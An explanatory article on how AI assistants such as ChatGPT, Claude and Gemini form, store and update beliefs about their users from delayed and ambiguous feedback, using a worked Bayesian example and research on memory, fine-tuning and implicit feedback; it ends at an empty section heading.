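# How AI assistants learn about their users when feedback is delayed and ambiguous

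## How assistants form and store beliefs about a user

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Each runs on a large language model, which computes a reply from the text it receives. A conversation does not by itself change the model, so on its own the model would start every conversation with no information from earlier ones. OpenAI began adding persistent memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, and its competitors followed. Persistent memory is information about a user that the software keeps after a conversation ends and supplies to the model in later ones.

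Someone who has mentioned once that she is vegetarian does not have to mention it again. But over months of use, the assistant also accumulates claims that she never explicitly made, about her tastes, patience, job or mood. A *user model* is everything an assistant holds, in stored notes or in its internal state, about what a particular user is like and wants. Internal state means the numbers that the language model computes while it reads, which can encode a guess about the user even if no note contains one. Any one of these claims can be called a "belief" because it affects the assistant's answers much as a belief would affect a person's, but the word implies nothing about whether the assistant has a mind.

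A hypothetical user, Ana, shows how such a belief can go wrong. One week in March, Ana has an exhibition catalogue due. She asks her assistant about printing costs and image rights, and four times that week she asks for a short answer. The assistant stores a note: *Ana prefers short answers.* In July, with no deadline, she asks what to look out for in the lease of a flat and gets three sentences. They are accurate but leave out the notice period, which a longer answer would have covered. Ana does not complain because nothing looks wrong to her. She has never seen the note and may not remember asking for brevity.

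### From a conversation to a note and back

Between Ana's request in March and the short answer in July, the software extracts notes from a conversation, stores or summarizes them, selects some for a later conversation, and places those in the text the model reads.

A language model usually does the extraction, picking out whatever looks useful for later. In ChatGPT's saved memories, the model sends a short piece of text to an internal tool named "bio", which stores, updates or deletes the entry. A user can trigger this with a command such as "remember that I don't own a car", but the model can also save something unasked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined traces of the tool in chat records that 80 users had obtained from OpenAI and donated. The model had saved nearly all of the 2,050 entries in those records unasked.

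An assistant can store what it learns about a user as a list of separate sentences, a set of short files by topic, or one running summary that the software rewrites from time to time. Once this material outgrows what the model can read at once, the software must select what to include. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 model could read a million tokens (word fragments) at a time, and a typical user's emails and photos exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's software therefore searches the user's data for items relevant to the request and condenses them to fit, a technique Google calls context packing.

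Placement is the simplest step and the one with the largest consequences. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models misuse memories, write it down in three lines. The memory store for a user $u$ is a set of sentences:

$$M_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$$

When the user sends a query $q$, the software joins the notes to the query to make a prompt:

$$p = [M_u \parallel q]$$

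The model, with its fixed parameters $\theta$, then produces a reply $y$ whose probabilities depend on that prompt:

$$y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

The March conversations, the catalogue and the Friday deadline are all missing from $p$. In July the model receives *Ana prefers short answers* and a question about a lease, and it cannot recover the circumstances in which Ana asked for brevity unless the extraction step recorded them. If the software assigned the claim a 60% probability in March, the sentence does not record that either.

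Real products don't match the formula exactly. Pulipaka and colleagues cite system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's first message) that outsiders had extracted from the products. These prompts suggest that assistants usually load one fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation. OpenAI now says ChatGPT is more selective and looks for context when it is likely to improve a response. That selection probably wouldn't help with the lease question, because a style preference looks relevant to every question, so the note about length would still be retrieved.

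### Saved facts, summaries and fresh inferences

Information that reaches the model this way varies in how closely it follows the user's own words. A saved fact is a single entry, such as *is an English teacher*, that stays the same until a person or program edits it. A summary of past chats condenses many conversations and changes when the software rewrites it. Each rewrite can drop details that seemed minor at the time or merge two unrelated remarks into one trait.

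The model can also draw an inference while it composes an answer, possibly without any saved note. Venkatachary gives examples from Google's testing. Gemini might find a receipt for heavy metal tickets in a user's email and start to suggest concerts, when the user had bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother. It might also plan a trip to Australia entirely around coffee for someone who likes coffee shops. In such cases the evidence, such as the receipt, may be accurate. The model makes the error while answering, and can make it again the next time it reads the same receipt. A user who finds nothing wrong in her saved notes has therefore checked only part of the user model.

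### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

ChatGPT has had three generations of memory. The 2024 version saved memories during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that these entries tended to go stale. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that reads across past chats and keeps a synthesized picture of the user up to date. For a year this process supplemented the saved memories. In June 2026 OpenAI released a version that it considers strong enough to be the foundation of the whole memory system, starting with paying users in the United States.

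OpenAI tested the three generations on whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences, and stays current as time passes. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's results for the last two generations. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and what Windows Report calls long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. Despite these large gains in a year, ChatGPT still failed to follow preferences in more than a quarter of cases.

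It is less clear that the gains help Ana. OpenAI illustrates a preference test with a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas, where the right behavior is to apply what is in memory. By that standard, a three-sentence answer about the lease could well count as a success. OpenAI illustrates staying current with a trip. The software should revise "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Ana's hurry was also tied to a date, but her note doesn't include it, so the passage of time alone gives the software no reason to correct the note.

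ChatGPT users can read a memory summary, correct it by typing or by highlighting a passage, and ask the assistant what it remembers. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the limits of these controls. The summary is high-level and may omit details. A list of sources may appear under a personalized reply, with links to the chat, file or email behind it, but it may not show every factor. The option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant bring a subject up less but deletes nothing. Switching Memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user switches it on again. Even with Memory off, ChatGPT still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Where the option exists, users can switch back to the older explicit list of memories.

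Claude's earlier memory, which some business customers still have, was a single synthesis of the user's chats that the software refreshed every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the current version saves individual topics during the conversation. In the company's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved, and the next conversation starts from the new date. This is plainly better for deadlines but might be worse for a matter like Ana's, because a daily synthesis could at least in principle compare one hurried week with the weeks around it, whereas a note written during a chat rests on what the user has said so far. The topic can still be revised if something in a later chat prompts it.

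Claude's memory is meant to hold things like communication preferences and working style, so a note like Ana's would be ordinary there. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a list of short files, one per topic, that the user can read, edit or delete, so Ana could find the note. Users can pause memory, which keeps the notes but stops their use, or reset it, which erases them permanently. By default Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores some items, such as immigration status and criminal history, even on request. Paying users also have a separate function that searches old chats when they ask about them. Under the older system, deleting a conversation also deleted the memory entries that came from it, but it no longer does. If Ana deleted her March chats, the note would remain without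 the conversations it was based on.

Gemini's Memory setting lets it consult a user's past chats and generate what Google calls personalised insights from them. The setting is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Gemini also keeps instructions that the user has given explicitly until the user deletes them. Another feature, Personal Intelligence, can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and past searches, but only if the user connects those services. Users can turn it off for a single chat or regenerate one reply without personalisation, so they can easily see what the user model contributed.

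Until recently, Gemini's users had no single place to read what it had stored about them. They can now open a memory summary by asking "What do you know about me?" and add, correct or delete details. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes the summary as a view of what Gemini "understands about you". Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported on November 10 that the feature was officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, though it already worked in a browser on a free account abroad. A day later, Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, told readers they could now check exactly what Gemini knows in a single window. That probably overstates what the window shows, because it lists stored insights and cannot include conclusions the model has yet to draw, such as from a receipt it processes next week.

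### Feedback, and why it settles so little

All of these systems learn about a user from feedback, broadly defined. Explicit feedback is a deliberate statement of preference or judgment, such as a rating, a correction or an instruction. Implicit feedback is behavior from which the software infers a preference, such as a click, a rephrased request, silence or a return visit. The same message can be explicit feedback about one occasion and only indirect evidence about another. "Short answer, please" states what Ana wants from an answer on that Tuesday in March, but it is indirect evidence of what she will want in July. The extraction step turned her instruction about one answer into a general claim about her.

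The first of two difficulties that run through the whole subject is that one signal can fit several explanations. Ana may like brevity in general, or she may have been short of time. She may have been reading on her phone between meetings, or reacting to a padded previous answer. She would have said much the same thing in March in each case, but how the assistant should behave in July depends on which explanation is true.

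The second difficulty is delayed feedback, where evidence of whether an answer served the user arrives long afterward or never. Suppose that in November Ana wants to leave the flat and discovers that she owes three months' rent. This is the best evidence anyone will get that the three-sentence answer was too short, and it arrives four months late. She has little reason to tell the assistant about it, or even to connect the two events. Venkatachary lists a milder version among known problems. Gemini recommends the second book in a series because the user bought the first, but misses that the user returned it the next day. That return left a record somewhere, whereas the evidence in Ana's case is in a letter from her landlord.

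An assistant can miss a correction even when the user makes it promptly and explicitly. In another of Google's examples, a user says "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later the assistant suggests a steakhouse.

### Facts, preferences, states and intentions

How much this matters depends on what kind of claim the note makes. That Ana works on exhibition catalogues is a fact, true or false regardless of what she wants, and it changes when, for example, she takes a new job. If she likes short answers, that is a lasting preference, which holds across many occasions and may drift over years. Being in a hurry is a passing state that ends without announcement. Planning to rent a flat is an intention, and it ends when she signs a lease or gives up the idea.

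Facts, preferences and passing states look alike once written down. OpenAI sorts the preferences that memory should respect into instructions, personal preferences or constraints, and implicit preferences, and gives "I live near San Francisco" as an example of the last. But that example is a fact that affects restaurant recommendations, and the scheme has no separate category for passing states. Dash and colleagues come closer to separating these, since they sort memories by the kind of mental state described and note that some kinds are more stable than others. They count intentions among the durable kinds, which seems doubtful for plans like dinner tonight or a trip in July. One entry they quote records that a user "has a fear of failure", particularly over major career decisions. That could be a settled trait or how the user felt the night before an interview, and the present tense fits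 both.

The note *Ana prefers short answers* describes a lasting preference, but the evidence behind it fits a passing state at least as well. A note that included the occasion, such as *asked for short answers four times in the week of a deadline*, would be a few words longer and would leave both readings open until July.

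## Updating a belief about a user step by step

The note about Ana is justified to the extent that her requests in March were more likely if she prefers short answers in general than if she doesn't. Bayes' rule uses that comparison to update the probability that she does. The probability before considering the evidence is called the *prior*, and the probability afterwards is called the *posterior*.

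The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable a signal is if the claim about the user is true than if it is false.

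Let $H$ be the claim that Ana generally likes short answers, with a prior probability of 0.5, or odds of 1. Suppose that people who generally like short answers ask for one in 30% of their conversations, and that other people do so in 20%, because anyone can be in a hurry. These figures are invented but plausible. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so one request raises the odds to 1.5 and the probability to 1.5/2.5 = 0.60.

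That is a small update for a request that looks like a plain statement of preference. The two figures affect the posterior only through their ratio. If they had been 90% and 60%, the posterior would still be 0.60, because people without the preference would still make the request two thirds as often as people with it.

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes this cycle. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the four requests in Ana's story would give a probability of 0.84. Suppose from here on that she asked a fifth time that week. The probability would then be 0.88, and the note would start to look reasonable.

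Conversations in which she doesn't ask for brevity are evidence too. Their likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so each one lowers the odds a little, and ten of them would bring 0.88 back down to 0.67. Software that writes a note when Ana asks for something, and writes nothing when she doesn't, never makes this correction. (The correction also requires that the assistant isn't already shortening its answers. If it is, she has no reason to ask, and her silence means much less.)

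### Five requests from one week

Multiplying by 1.5 each time assumes that the requests are independent once Ana's general taste is known, meaning that one request wouldn't help predict the next. The catalogue deadline breaks this assumption. If she was short of time on Monday, she was probably short of time on Thursday, whatever she likes in general.

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses the example to explain double counting. It adds that two different newspapers relying on one wire report are better evidence than two copies of one paper, but worse than two independent reports. Ana's requests are probably like the two newspapers that share a wire report.

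There is a standard formula for how much such evidence is worth. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give it for $k$ measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Together they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. With five requests and a correlation of 0.9, the result is about 1.1. Raising 1.5 to that power gives a posterior of 0.61, against 0.88 for five independent requests. More requests of the same kind would hardly help, since even a hundred would be worth only 1.11.

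The formula is an approximation because requests are yes-or-no events. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3 independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the middle two cases, which is slightly too high.

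The posterior can be even lower if the calculation accounts for hurried weeks. Suppose Ana is in a hurry one week in five, and in those weeks she asks for brevity in 80% of her conversations regardless of her general taste. In other weeks she asks in 17.5% of them if she likes short answers and in 5% if she doesn't. These rates average to the same 30% and 20% as before, so a single request still gives a posterior of 0.60. But two requests in two conversations in the same week give 0.54, and five out of five give almost exactly 0.50. A run of requests is strong evidence that the week is a hurried one, and in a hurried week her requests carry no information about her taste. Under these assumptions, the assistant should have learned almost nothing in March about Ana's general taste.

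Whether 0.61 or 0.50 is closer to the truth depends on facts about Ana that nobody has measured, but both are far below 0.88. Five requests spread over five unrelated months could justify an estimate close to 0.88. To distinguish the two cases, the software needs a record of when and in what circumstances she made each request. A system that merges repeated requests into one undated sentence gets a roughly correct estimate for the deadline week by accident, but discards good evidence when the requests are spread over months.

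### Why a best guess is not enough

Whether the probability that Ana likes short answers is 0.60 or 0.88, the best guess is that she does. An assistant that stores only this guess can't distinguish a 40% chance that she wants more detail from a 12% chance. The difference matters for the question about the lease, where a 40% chance is a good reason to mention the notice period anyway, but it hardly matters for a question about opening hours.

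A best guess recorded without a probability also can't be updated properly. If the software treats *Ana prefers short answers* as true, its probability is 1 and its odds are infinite, and multiplying by any likelihood ratio above zero leaves them infinite. In practice, a language model that reads the note may still deviate from it, but how far it deviates doesn't depend on the strength of the original evidence.

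*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tests this problem in personal agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks for a user. The agents had to learn a simulated user's mix of preferences among several skills. Counting past choices identified the favorite and ranked the options fairly well, but badly misestimated how strongly the user preferred one to another. Language models with a memory estimated this even less accurately.

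Keeping probabilities doesn't help if the list of possibilities leaves out the right one. Ana might like short answers about logistics and long ones about contracts. If the software's only options are "likes short answers" and "doesn't like short answers", more evidence will make it more confident in one of two wrong descriptions.

### The flight experiment

An assistant's reasoning is hard to check against real conversations because nobody knows exactly what it should have concluded from them. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) therefore built a task in which the correct conclusion can be computed. An assistant helps a simulated user choose flights over five rounds. In each round, the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then reveals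 which flight they wanted, but not why.

Each simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features. A weight of −1 on price, for example, is a strong preference for cheap flights. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 users once the completely indifferent one is left out. A user with weights $\theta$ scores a flight $o$ with features $\phi(o)$ as

$$r(o; \theta) = \theta^{\top} \phi(o)$$

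and picks the flight with the highest score.

A short program can apply Bayes' rule exactly because there are only 624 possible users. Qiu and colleagues call theirs the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by giving every user equal probability. After each choice, it removes the users who would have picked a different flight and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It then bases its next recommendation on the average weights of the remaining users.

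After each round, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where a random guess is right a third of the time. They also recruited 720 people to play the assistant for 48 of the simulated users.

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
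| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

Even the Bayesian Assistant, which reasons exactly, gets about one choice in five wrong at the end, because five choices don't fully determine four weights. But most of the language models barely improved after the first round. The best of them, Llama 3 70B, needed five choices to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian Assistant had after one. People started near the bottom in accuracy and gained eight points, more than any model except Llama 3 70B, but still fell far short of the Bayesian Assistant. They tended to fall back on simple rules. When one user mainly wanted to leave early and didn't care about price, many participants still recommended the cheapest flight.

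Gemma 2 9B's accuracy stayed at 37% when Qiu and colleagues extended the task to 30 rounds, which suggests that the model wasn't just learning slowly. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy only to 39%. When they gave it the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user in words, it got 38%. This last result matters most for memory, because those conclusions amount to an ideal note about the user, and the model made almost no use of them.

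### Teaching with guesses instead of answers

Qiu and colleagues then gave three of the smaller models further training (fine-tuning) on 6,240 example conversations. In one version, called oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommends the flight the user wants. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it recommends what the Bayesian Assistant would have, which is wrong about 40% of the time. Despite these errors, all three models did better after Bayesian teaching. In the final round, Gemma 2 9B reached 76% after Bayesian teaching and 61% after oracle teaching, compared with 75% and 62% for Llama 3 8B and 68% and 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

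A model can learn more from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, than from answers that are always right. In the first round, the conversation doesn't determine the right answer, so a model trained to give it learns from examples whose output doesn't follow from the input. The Bayesian Assistant bases every recommendation on the user's choices so far, so its mistakes are ones a good reasoner would make with the same information. Across five rounds, its examples show how far each new choice should shift the recommendation.

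Two control experiments support this explanation. The first tested whether errors alone help, perhaps by stopping the model from memorizing its examples. When the researchers replaced 40% of the answers in oracle teaching with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The second tested whether the benefit came from the Bayesian Assistant passing on its correct starting assumption that all 624 users are equally common. Gemma still reached 71% and 66% when taught by versions with deliberately mistaken priors, so the correct prior explains at most part of the benefit. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on what its users turned out to want would be doing something close to oracle teaching, and might get the weaker result.

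Fine-tuning on flights also helped with other purchases. On hotels, Gemma's score rose from 37% to 53% with oracle teaching and to 66% with Bayesian teaching. On a web shopping task with real products, it rose from 54% to 61% with oracle teaching and to 73% with Bayesian teaching. Training directly on shopping data gave 84%, so fine-tuning on flights produced only part of the improvement that direct training did.

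Real people were harder to predict than simulated users. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose flights. Their choices matched these preferences only 60% of the time. The original models did well with these participants from the start, since most people want cheap flights, but didn't improve as they saw more choices. That is good enough for a typical traveller but not for one with unusual preferences. With simulated users, the original Gemma did worse the further a person's preferences were from what it assumed at the outset.

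The fine-tuned models improved with human users and beat the Bayesian Assistant that had taught them. This is probably because the Bayesian Assistant's likelihoods are all 1 or 0, so a single careless choice permanently removes the true user from the list. Likelihoods like Ana's 0.3 and 0.2 allow for such mistakes, so they are better suited to people who sometimes choose at random or in a hurry.

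These results came from easier conditions than an ordinary assistant faces. The simulated users never changed their preferences, and they revealed the right answer immediately after every recommendation, whereas Ana's evidence about the lease arrived four months late. Picking one of three flights is also a far clearer signal than "short answer, please".

### Inside the fine-tuned models

A model can make the same recommendations as a Bayesian reasoner without holding the corresponding beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether this is true of the same fine-tuned models, concentrating on Gemma. It measures "Bayes accuracy", the share of recommendations that match the Bayesian Assistant's. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.84 and the oracle-taught one 0.69, while the original was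 close to chance.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then shuffled the first four rounds, which had no significant effect on either fine-tuned model. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which multiplies likelihood ratios. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so the order of past choices should make no difference if preferences are fixed. They also made some of the user's choices random. One random choice had no significant effect, but three lowered both models' scores. A model that matches the Bayesian Assistant can still pick a flight the user doesn't prefer. With three random choices, the Bayesian Assistant itself picked the flight the user truly preferred only 42% of the time, down from 81%.

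The Bayesian-taught model also seems to have learned something about uncertainty. When it disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it usually favoured the program's second choice. Across cases, its uncertainty correlated with the program's at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the oracle-taught model. It was more decisive than the program, giving its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with the program's 0.46. Tsvilodub and colleagues think this may mean the model is less sensitive to small differences in uncertainty. It isn't clearly overconfident, since Qiu and colleagues found that it was right about 76% of the time.

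The researchers used probes, simple statistical models trained to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. Starting in the middle layers, the probes recovered approximate versions of the Bayesian Assistant's prior and posterior from both fine-tuned models, and did so more accurately from the Bayesian-taught model than from the other. They could hardly recover them at all from the original model.

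A belief that a probe can read may still have no effect on what the model does. To test for this, Tsvilodub and colleagues partly overwrote each model's internal activity with a pattern typical of a certain kind of user, such as one who wants short flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. On a scale where a model that never changes its recommendation gets 0.5, the Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the oracle-taught model 0.52. So the oracle-taught model contained some information about the user that barely influenced its recommendations. When they fed its decoded beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule, Bayes accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The same step added only 0.02 for the Bayesian-taught model, which was already using nearly all the information the probes could find.

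A model can calculate a posterior in two equivalent ways: by revising a running belief after each choice, or by going back over all the choices at once. In an exploratory test, the researchers blocked parts of the model's attention to force it towards one method or the other. Bayes accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model could still look back at every choice, and to 0.56 when it had to rely on a running belief. Blocking attention does some damage in any case, but the difference suggests that the model mostly rereads the evidence. An assistant with persistent memory often can't do that, because it has a note about earlier conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Skill at weighing evidence that is still available to reread may therefore not carry over to it.

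These findings come from one task and from models with at most nine billion parameters. They also vary between models. Overwriting the belief worked less well in Llama and hardly at all in Qwen.

### What newer models do with evidence

Qiu and colleagues left open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words before answering, would do better. No one seems to have repeated the flight task with models from late 2026, but experiments on related tasks give a partial answer.

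In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) gave seven models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, about the simplest task in which evidence accumulates. Letters arrive one per message, and the model must say which of two letters appeared more often, so every letter should count equally. When the models answered directly, they gave far too much weight to the last few letters and did little better than guessing. When they could reason first, they weighted the letters nearly equally because they went back over them and wrote down running counts, which takes more computation the more letters there are. Without that reasoning, their answers got worse and more confident over ten games, even though they learned each time whether they had been right.

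So the order of the evidence affects these models' predictions when it shouldn't. *Everything Is Prediction*, which treats machine learning as a form of Bayesian inference, makes the same criticism of language models in general: their predictions change with the order of the examples they read. If a user's preference is fixed, this is a mistake. An assistant that answers directly might give Ana's request on Friday several times the weight of her request on Monday. Giving recent evidence extra weight makes sense if preferences change, but the amount should depend on how often they change, not on where a message comes in a conversation.

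Guiomar and Torre (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, also found that extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions that a broad set of recent models drew from evidence. It helped much less with choosing what evidence to collect, a skill an assistant needs when deciding whether to ask the user a question.

Results are weaker when the evidence is scattered through a long history. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which users reveal their preferences only through behavior and choices. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6 on histories of 32,000 tokens and 41.4 on histories of 128,000. A much smaller model with a purpose-built memory scored 62.9 and 51.9, so a better memory system helps, but its score also fell as the history grew.

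A model may also fail to act on a correct conclusion about a user. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models read up to 50 film ratings, infer which of four types a user belonged to, and predict the user's rating of another film. They measured the distance between the models' probabilities and the exact ones on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100. From the smallest Llama 3 model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating. Some distance was unavoidable because the models saw only average ratings for each type. In a simpler test with coin flips, larger models often became too certain. The study used the same generations of Llama and Qwen as Qiu and colleagues, so its results are weak evidence about current products, but they are consistent with Gemma's failure to use a correct description of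 the user.

The most recent evidence is the most encouraging. Shao and colleagues also tested how well four current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, combine six reports from two sources. They tried telling the models to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and the mean squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose by 0.044. The rule itself introduces almost exactly that much error, so their answers without the instruction had been nearly perfect.

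The instruction made answers from Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, worse by about 0.03 when the reports were independent and better by about 0.03 when they were copies. A memory system that counted Ana's requests at most once a week would have the same trade-off. It would help with the deadline in March, but it would lose information in an ordinary week when she asked for brevity on two days for unrelated reasons.

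The strongest models can do this arithmetic when they have the numbers. Shao and colleagues supplied all of them in the prompt, including the prior, the reliability of each report and how much the reports depended on each other. Ana's conversations don't contain these numbers, so her assistant would have to estimate how often people who like short answers ask for them, how often everyone else does, and whether her request on Thursday had the same cause as the one on Monday.

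## What ambiguous signals reveal about a user

The hardest part of estimating a likelihood ratio is usually working out how often the signal would occur if the claim about the user were false, because that requires thinking of the signal's other possible causes. Designers of search engines and recommender systems (software that chooses posts, films or products for each user) have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. Much of what they learned applies to assistants, but assistants often lack the information that makes a click on a search page useful.

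### Clicks and the order of the options

A user who clicks a link to an article may be interested in the article. She may also have clicked because the link was at the top of the page, because the headline was exaggerated, or by accident.

Position is probably the best understood of these rival explanations. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick up to three they would like to read. The researchers rotated the posts so each was at the top for some participants and further down for others. Moving a post from the top to the bottom half lowered its odds of selection by about 40%. It didn't significantly change what participants thought of the post's relevance, trustworthiness or quality, and they rarely named position as a reason for their choices. So the extra selections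 at the top weren't evidence that people thought better of those posts, and asking people why they chose them wouldn't have revealed the effect of position. *Paper Skygest* (2026) reports strong position effects on likes and reposts in a live feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, although posts near the top of a live feed may differ from the rest in other ways.

If an assistant lists three restaurants and the user chooses the first, that choice alone doesn't show whether the user likes that kind of restaurant or tends to take the first suggestion. Shuffling the order would separate the two explanations, but only over many lists.

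*Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) describes a way to learn from search clicks without shuffling the results. It draws on an eye-tracking study in which 36 students searched with Google. The students usually read from the top down to the result just below the last one they clicked. Someone who clicks only the third result has therefore probably seen the first two and passed over them. The click is evidence that the third result is more relevant than those two, but not that it is good. It gives no information about the eighth result, which the user probably never saw. Under this method, a click is informative only if the user skipped a higher-ranked result.

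Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, checked whether such comparisons are accurate. They used records of 16 students answering ten questions with Google, moved every clicked result to the top of the list, and compared the new order with relevance judgments from five assessors. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the order didn't change because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The comparisons stayed accurate for students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten in reverse.

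Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved how well software can learn from a user who never reveals the best option, only a somewhat better one. If the user's preferences are a weighted sum of an item's features, the average shortfall from the best possible result after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the possible improvement that a typical correction achieves, and $\xi_t$ is how far the correction in round $t$ falls short of that. $R$ is the size of the item descriptions and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is the size of the user's true weights, and both are fixed. The second term halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The first term is an average of errors, so it doesn't shrink if the feedback stays equally misleading. More hurried requests from Ana would count toward the first term.

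An assistant usually gives one answer at a time, so the user can't show a preference by choosing between answers. But some messages still make a comparison. If Ana replies "shorter, please" to a 600-word answer, that is good evidence that she wanted fewer than 600 words on that occasion. She hasn't said how many fewer, so if the assistant responds with three sentences, it is guessing at the length she wants.

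### Accepted defaults and silence

People accept a default because it suits them, because they don't care, or because they didn't notice that they had a choice. Gonçalves and Jagadish (2016), in *Bsmooth*, estimated how much acceptance is due to inertia. Their software had to guess whether a search term in a film database, such as "tom hanks", meant a person, a character or a title. Some paid online workers had to choose the meaning themselves, while others saw one meaning already selected and could leave it. For "angelina jolie", the default meaning received 71% of the choices when workers had to choose and 80% when it was already selected, which suggests that inertia accounts for nine percentage points. The average difference over 62 search terms was about five points.

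The researchers then repeated the test with defaults they knew to be wrong, where satisfaction couldn't explain much of the acceptance, and again found about five points. This is encouraging, but the figure probably doesn't apply to assistants. The workers could see all the options, and their only task was to choose one. When Ana accepted three sentences about her lease, she couldn't see the longer answer. A company could still use the method by showing some users both versions and comparing their choices with those of users who see only one.

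Silence is even harder to interpret. Search researchers distinguish good abandonment, where the results page answered the question, from bad abandonment, where the user gave up. Ana's silence in July fits neither well, since she was satisfied with an incomplete answer. It could also have meant that she had stopped reading, or that the evidence would come later, as it did in November. Later behavior helps distinguish some of these possibilities. A user who asks the same question again the next day was probably not satisfied, and one who mentions in a later chat that she followed the advice at least read it.

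Users also send signals on purpose. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many deliberately clicked, skipped or searched to change what the apps recommended. In the paper's example, a user skips videos of a kind she normally enjoys because her feed has become repetitive. Software that treats her skips as dislike gets her taste wrong, though it may still give her the variety she wanted. A skip after a long run of similar videos is therefore weaker evidence of dislike than a skip of the first one. Interviews with 34 people can't show how common this behavior is, but users who know that an assistant keeps notes might similarly overstate a preference so that the assistant remembers it.

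### Long sessions and return visits

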